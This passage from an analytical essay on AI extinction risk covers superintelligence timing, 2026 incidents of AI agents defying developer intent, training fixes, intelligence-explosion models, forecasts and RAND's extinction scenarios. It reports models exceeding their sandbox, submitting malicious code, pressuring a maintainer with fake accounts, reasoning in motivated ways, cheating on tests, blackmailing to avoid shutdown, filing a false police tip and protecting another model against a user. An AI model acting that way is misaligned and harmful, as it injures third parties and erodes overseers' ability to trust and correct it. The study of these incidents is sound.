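Those delays are probably too short, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model. To get an average of 40 remaining years, the model uses a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year for everyone, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short wait by a factor of about three.

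In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. MIRI would object that the dangerous system would already exist during the pause and might act before the safety research was finished. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

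The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considered only the interests of existing people, and he wrote in the comments on the paper that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct view or the one he holds overall.

### Counting the deaths

A small calculation shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose people can launch a superintelligence now or wait ten years, and waiting halves the chance that it kills everyone. Suppose also that a successful launch immediately ends deaths from all other causes, an assumption that strongly favors launching now. During a ten-year wait, 620 million people would die whom an immediate success would have saved. The table counts only the eight billion people alive today.

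| Chance of extinction if launched now | Chance after ten years | Expected deaths if launched now | Expected deaths after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 400 million | 800 million |
| 14% | 7% | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 50% | 25% | 4 billion | 2.5 billion |

In the first row, waiting leads to 620 million ordinary deaths, plus a 2.5% chance that AI kills the remaining 7.4 billion people. Launching now is better only if the risk starts below about 14%. Someone who shares Irving's 50% estimate should therefore want to wait, even if they care only about people already alive. But if ten years of research did nothing to reduce the risk, waiting would only add deaths.

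The answer changes if future generations count. About 130 million babies are born each year, so another thousand years at that rate would add 130 billion people. In the 5% row, waiting leads to 400 million extra deaths among people alive today, but it also cuts the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points, which saves more than three billion future lives on average. Even if waiting cut the risk by only half a percentage point, it would still save more lives than it lost. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for a similar reason.

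A superintelligence could protect future generations as well as present ones from other threats, which is a reason to build it sooner. If war, disease and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, waiting ten years for a superintelligence that removed them would add about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. If the wait also halved a 5% risk from AI, it would still be safer, because it would remove 2.5 points and add one. If the risk from AI was only 1%, halving it would remove half a point while the wait added one, so even someone who cared mainly about future generations should want to go ahead.

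## Whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions

Waiting to build superintelligence helps only if people use the time to get better at making AI do what they intend. In 2026, several AI systems did things on the real internet that their developers plainly hadn't wanted, so there is now some direct evidence of how good people are at controlling what AI does.

### The July 2026 incident

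One of the best-documented cases happened during a routine test of hacking skill. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers gave the agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's systems on 28 July. The agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

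In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by submitting malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

The conditions of the test explain some of this. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the exercises incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme attempts. Nobody had told the models not to manipulate people, which most human professionals wouldn't need to be told. AISI said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

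Mythos 5's actions may be more excusable. Its written reasoning used the word "personas" for the people it was targeting, as if they were characters in the exercise, and hacking exercises do sometimes include invented people. If there was good reason to think these people were invented too, the incident would mainly show a factual mistake that clearer information might have prevented.

### Would the facts have stopped it?

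*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that excuse by replaying the incident at AISI. During a long task, a model often works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from the edited summary while another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

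When the researchers gave Mythos 5 about four clarifications and asked it separately about the attack, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

A plain prohibition worked 22 times out of 25, while none of the 16 pieces of information about who would get hurt worked. A model that usually obeys prohibitions but doesn't respond to information about harm is better than one that ignores orders, but it is still worrying because nobody can write a prohibition for every harm in advance.

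The replays start after the model has planned the attack, so they can't show how often it would begin one. The researchers also counted preparations for an attack as continuing it. The results for other models depend on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

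Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was also an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it treated the correct year, 2026, as evidence that the whole environment was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models used, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the target wasn't real, whereas honest mistakes would at least occasionally have supported the opposite conclusion.

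The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They can't be sure, because they had no access to training details and relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. But the replays make the innocent explanation much weaker. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

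### Other models in similar situations

To test whether the incident was a fluke, the same researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them two to five times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
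|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
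| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three generations, while the rate for Anthropic's fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

Neither trend is easy to interpret. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might behave better when real people are involved, though it was still breaking the rules of the exercise. Anthropic's newer models may have behaved well because they suspected that their alignment was being tested. They suspected this much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the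 improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think their results can settle the question.

### Incidents outside AISI's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. Claude had a stronger excuse here, because it had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a setup error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of those records showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look, and Claude did that review, so the search is weaker evidence of a low rate than the 481 million total implies.

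A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data or on its own tools. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, and falsely claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access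 for its internal evaluations.

OpenAI has also disclosed six cases in which its models hid mistakes or broke rules (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). Lists like these show that such incidents happen at more than one company, but not how often, since companies choose where to look and what to publish.

### Cheating rates

Tests can measure how often AI systems cheat, because testers know how many times they ran each task. Cheating here means completing a task by a method that its rules forbid or its designers didn't intend. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's hacking evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tasks had clear rules and a proper route to the solution, but all five models, from OpenAI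 and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models from more companies across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

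One Google model cheats in most runs and another cheats in one run out of twelve, so present training methods don't inevitably produce models that cheat often. That supports the optimists. But a company that ran a million tasks at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would still have 8,000 cases of cheating to catch, if ordinary work led the model to cheat as often as Gray Swan's scenarios do. The 25 scenarios are also a small sample of the situations an AI will meet.

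### Training models to behave better

The best evidence that developers can fix such behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic put AI models into fictional dilemmas, and some did seriously unethical things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models.

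Researchers first tried the obvious method of showing Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then tried examples that looked much less like the tests, in which a human user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the largest set of direct examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why), the rate was 19%.

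In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents persisted through later rounds of training.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training leaves an AI with the right goals only in the situations it covered. The results of the direct method fit this prediction quite well. The models did better on the test they had practised for, but not on separate audits of their conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Such training can even make the testers' job harder, because the test stops revealing a problem that is still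 there. The advice and the stories improved behaviour in situations very unlike the training, which is evidence against at least the strongest form of the prediction.

These encouraging results may not extend to every model or task. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why the methods work, and call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem". By May 2026 Anthropic had used the methods on every model it had released since Opus 4.5. Mythos 5 came out in June, presumably with similar training, and targeted a stranger's software in July. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions about right and wrong than to long, difficult tasks.

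Anthropic's own researchers have also become more cautious. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is compatible with the earlier one, because a method can work impressively on one family of tests and still fall short elsewhere, but it makes that method harder to treat as a general solution.

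### Why the risk is low for now

Anthropic doesn't think its present models are likely to cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

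METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that second judgement in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

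This is reassuring about 2026, since a low risk of catastrophe means an even lower risk of extinction, but it is much less reassuring about later years. A model that is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage will become less safe as it improves, unless something else improves too, and METR's own measurements show AI taking on longer and longer tasks. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

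### From breaking rules to harming humanity

None of the incidents shows an AI with a lasting aim to harm humans. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an assigned exercise, and it attacked a stranger because the stranger's software looked like a way in. A direct prohibition usually stopped it. Anthropic found that the models in its four hacking incidents kept to the exercise, didn't conceal their actions and sometimes stopped on their own. An AI with a lasting aim of its own would probably pursue it across unrelated tasks, even when that hurt its performance on them.

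But Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be indifferent to people rather than hostile, which fairly describes how Mythos 5 behaved on a very small scale. The incident doesn't support the part of their argument about long-term goals, because the model's reason to attack the maintainer ended with the exercise. A developer could unintentionally give a similar model a longer-lasting reason by assigning it an open-ended job, such as raising a company's profits.

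There is also some evidence that learning to cheat can lead models to do worse things. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, none of which it had been trained to do. The model was experimental, so the result doesn't show that released models have changed in the same way, but it does mean that developers can't dismiss cheating as harmless. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic also describes models that worked against a user's instructions to protect another model, which eagerness to finish the task doesn't explain very well.

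Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that people reacted much as the owners of their paperclip-stealing robot did. AISI noticed the misconduct within days and tightened its security, and Anthropic's next models did better. The response to the false police tip was slower. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay hardly mattered because a police website had marked the tip as spam, but it could matter a great deal with a more capable model and a more serious lie.

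### From good behaviour to safety

The opposite inference, that later models will be safe because today's behave well, is no stronger. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 100 scenarios, and by that measure it was one of the two safest models. But it held back mainly because the attack was impractical, and its more capable successors attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. Some of GPT-5.5's good behaviour may therefore have been due to a lack of ability.

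The case for Opus 5.5 is stronger, since it mostly objected that attacking would be wrong or out of scope. It never tried to deliver an attack in 300 runs. But a model that attacked in 1% of runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 with no attacks, so the result can't rule out a rate slightly below 1%. More runs could rule out lower rates, but they wouldn't help if the model recognised this kind of test every time, which is roughly what MIRI expects of a clever AI with bad goals.

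But a pessimist who explains good conduct as pretence and bad conduct as proof has stopped learning from the evidence. Mythos 5.1's rate of misconduct was a tiny fraction of Mythos 5's, which should lower anyone's estimate of the danger at least a little, and by much more if the same improvement shows up where models have no reason to suspect a test. Researchers could look for it in records of ordinary use, or in simulations so realistic that models can't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about goals would look increasingly doubtful if rates of misconduct stayed near zero there while the models became much more capable, and if training on one kind of situation kept improving behaviour in very different ones.

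Sceptics should become more worried if more capable models misbehave more despite serious efforts to train this out of them, or if models stop obeying explicit prohibitions. The most alarming discovery would be a model that kept pursuing the same goal across different jobs, when nobody had given it that goal, and hid this from its developers. One well-confirmed case of this would be much stronger evidence for the extinction argument than thousands of cases of cheating on tests.

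Finding such a goal, or showing that there isn't one, may require looking inside the model, because its behaviour alone is consistent with either possibility. Lindsey's team has had some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models. But a complete account of how a model works has proved so difficult that the team has shifted to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

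## How fast AI is improving and whether it speeds up its own progress

METR thought the risk from current models was low mainly because these models can't yet do enough damage. How long that remains true depends on how fast AI improves. Companies now use AI to help build AI, so the pace could increase.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model's success rate is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

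In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in the autumn of 2028.

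The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the true horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. This doesn't account for the growth since March 2025, because the best models were already past the easier range by then.

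Other measures have risen quickly too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In mathematics, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Klainerman writes that as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together. About a month later, OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts across many fields of mathematics.

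Mathematics and programming are unusually well suited to AI training because a computer can check the answers. This lets companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, each mostly about programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

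AI does look weaker at that kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

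Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar objection using data from inside the AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only about a year and a half. The delay would be longer if real work improves more slowly than benchmarks do, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon did grow more slowly between June and October.

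### How an intelligence explosion would work

In Good's loop, each machine designs a better one, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The loop leads to an intelligence explosion only if AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

A simple model makes this precise. Let *A* be AI's ability and *E* the total research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that

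*A* = *E*^*r*

The number *r* says how well research pays off. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles ability. If *r* is 0.5, doubling the effort raises ability by only 41%. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that effort builds up at a rate equal to AI's ability:

d*E*/d*t* = *A*

To double its ability, the AI has to multiply the total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes that many times as much work as the last. But the AI doing the work is also twice as able. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work, done at twice the speed, so it takes about 11% less time than the one before. If *r* is 0.7, the work grows 2.69 times and each doubling takes about 35% more time.

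The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as able.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 8 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the "explosion" starts fairly gently. If the equations held forever, though, doubling times would shrink so quickly that ability would become infinite after about nine years. This is physically impossible, so the model must stop applying at some point.

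The starting speed also matters. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses a similar loop, but adds an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research. If that jump cut the first doubling to a month, every time in the table would be a twelfth as long. All ten doublings would take about six months with *r* at 1.2 and about four and a half years with *r* at 0.7. So AI could improve very fast even if *r* were below 1 and progress were gradually slowing.

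### Is r above 1?

Nobody knows whether *r* is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and finds values on both sides of 1. These estimates are very uncertain because researchers have only rough measures of how much effort went into each field and how much progress resulted. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but says this conclusion rests on limited data and simplified models.

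Precise forecasts can hide how little anyone knows. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five AI company employees. The reader thought crude estimates could still be useful if nobody mistook the formal presentation for evidence.

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that good ideas become harder to find. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. By the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is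 trained on, discoveries that can be made only once.

That is a good reason not to take an explosion for granted, but the Moore's law example is weaker evidence against one than it seems. An 18-fold increase over roughly 20 doublings means that each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the last. If every doubling in AI's ability also doubled the research that AI could do, effort would easily keep up with a 15% rise in difficulty. But AI research might get harder much faster than chip design did, which is why the estimates of *r* matter so much.

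The model also leaves out computing power. Researchers usually have to test their ideas by training AI models, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) looked at data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Its baseline model suggested that extra thinking could largely make up for a shortage of chips. But if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest models, the shortage could still limit it. It isn't yet clear from the data which is closer to the truth.

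In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think there are ways around both this problem and the months it takes to train a new AI from scratch. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so an AI that kept finding such algorithms could keep shortening both.

Work that only people can do might also slow the loop. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster, however clever the AI was. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research can therefore grow only as fast as AI's effective computing power grows or this human share shrinks, whichever is slower. An explosion happens only if that growth, after allowing for duplicated work, outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas.

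Even with better algorithms, power stations would still have to be built, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully. These are strong reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion would transform everyday life within months. But Eth and Davidson describe an explosion that happens entirely in software, on chips that companies already own. A dangerous system could then exist long before most people noticed any difference at work, though what it could do to them would still depend on the physical world.

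### Whether the loop has started

AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company gave METR access to internal data and staff, and METR judged that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

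Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

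1. AI gets better because of improved algorithms and because companies use more computing power to train it. If algorithms alone account for the extra speed, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Allowing for some uncertainty about METR's result, she uses two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, then doubling the output takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
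3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still, perhaps ten times as much as people would do without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's answer, though both figures are rough. If she is right, AI has had a striking success, but there is also evidence that computing power is a serious bottleneck, since ten times the work only doubled the pace.

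A doubled pace doesn't show that *r* is above 1, because a company might get one large boost from handing over its programming to AI and then continue steadily at the new speed. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic's public models, taken alone, could fit this pattern, with one jump when Mythos arrived and little change in the trend otherwise, but he thinks the company's unreleased models rule it out. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A year of data from one company is a short record for predicting the next few doublings.

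Klainerman doubts that any existing system improves itself in the sense Good meant. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, but people designed its learning method. AlphaEvolve comes closer to what Good meant, because it has improved some of the algorithms used to train the language model inside it. Klainerman compares these efforts to those of biologists trying to create life, who have made progress on many parts of a cell but can't get the parts to sustain one another. He also asks what an AI would be optimising if it had to invent general relativity instead of improving on Newton.

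People still have important jobs in AI research. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* notes that they choose the goals, check the results and run the huge computing systems. But research can speed up a great deal while people keep those jobs, as it apparently has at Anthropic. Klainerman's argument would matter most if further progress needed a new idea that only people could supply. In that case, AI might quickly make the improvements possible with present methods, and progress might then stall until someone thought of the new idea.

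### Why forecasts differ by decades

Forecasts based on developments inside AI companies tend to give very short timelines. Axios reports that Anthropic thinks Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the company's internal data that this work will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

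The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) seem to expect much slower progress. The institute surveyed them in April and May 2026, along with superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

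The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks. It can't cost more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work. The forecast is also for the date when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

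*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses a narrower milestone called the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such an AI could still be a poor lawyer or therapist, so someone could consistently expect an Automated Coder in 2027 and the panel's AGI much later.

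An AI could also be dangerous without being on sale, cheap, or good at every office job. So the panel's 2050 date isn't an estimate of when AI could first threaten humanity, and the survey doesn't give one.

But different definitions don't explain the whole gap. If automated research led to an intelligence explosion, the remaining occupations would probably be automated within a few years. Most of the panel evidently didn't expect that to happen soon. Even so, the experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, assuming it arrived this century.

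The panel may have underestimated how fast AI would improve at software. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This is a reason to give less weight to the later half of the panel's range, though 2050 could still be correct, since the panel may be right that other occupations are much harder to automate than programming.

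Forecasters can also overreact to this kind of surprise. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours. It comes from harder tasks, so the comparison is loose, but her January guess now looks reasonable.

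### Why speed matters to extinction

The speed of progress affects how many warnings people get, and how many mistakes they can correct, before an AI becomes strong enough to resist them. Suppose it takes a year to notice a new kind of AI misconduct, agree on a response and put a rule into force. If time horizons double once a year, the rule will apply to systems that can handle tasks twice as long as the systems that prompted it could. If they double every 3.6 months, the tasks will be ten times as long, and the rule may already be out of date.

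Carlsmith's hope that serious incidents would lead to recalls, laws and treaties therefore depends on having enough time between the first serious incident and the first AI that could take power. Five years would allow several rounds of correction, but six months might not be enough for one. Fast progress also makes it more likely that, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, the first dangerous AI will be very different from the ones researchers have studied.

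Companies also have unreleased models, so the first warnings may be visible only to people with a commercial reason not to share them. Anthropic told METR that it redacted information to avoid helping other developers catch up. That motive is reasonable, but governments and the public must then judge the speed of progress without most of the best evidence.

Fast progress doesn't by itself give an AI bad goals, and slower progress helps only if people heed the warnings. AI that speeds up other research might also speed up alignment research, but alignment would have to improve at least as fast as AI's abilities. Alignment research is also harder to check, because an automated test can measure whether a program runs faster but can't show whether an AI is only pretending to be safe.

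*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* recommends watching for early signs of such an explosion and putting strong technical safeguards in place before automating AI research. Anthropic has already roughly doubled the pace of its research through automation, but METR credits the company's safeguards with only a limited role in keeping the risk low.

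## Whether an AI could kill every human

An AI with the wrong goals that could get past every safeguard would still have to reach every group of people on Earth to cause extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how it would do that. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to work out whether any method would succeed.

### RAND's three scenarios

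Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by analysing how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, three dangers that people often call existential. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a disaster that left survivors.

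One convincing scenario could refute a hypothesis like this, but failing to find one, even after examining many, would not prove it. The results therefore offer only limited reassurance.

The RAND team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways the team thought AI might start a nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons systems itself. But the world's 12,000 or so warheads would be too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, even if an AI launched them all. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects such a war to be cataclysmic but expects some people to survive it.

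The team was more worried about pathogens. It considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat but couldn't determine how likely one was. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would then have to reach every one of them. By then, the power stations and data centres it needed might have stopped working, because the people who ran them would be dead or in hiding.

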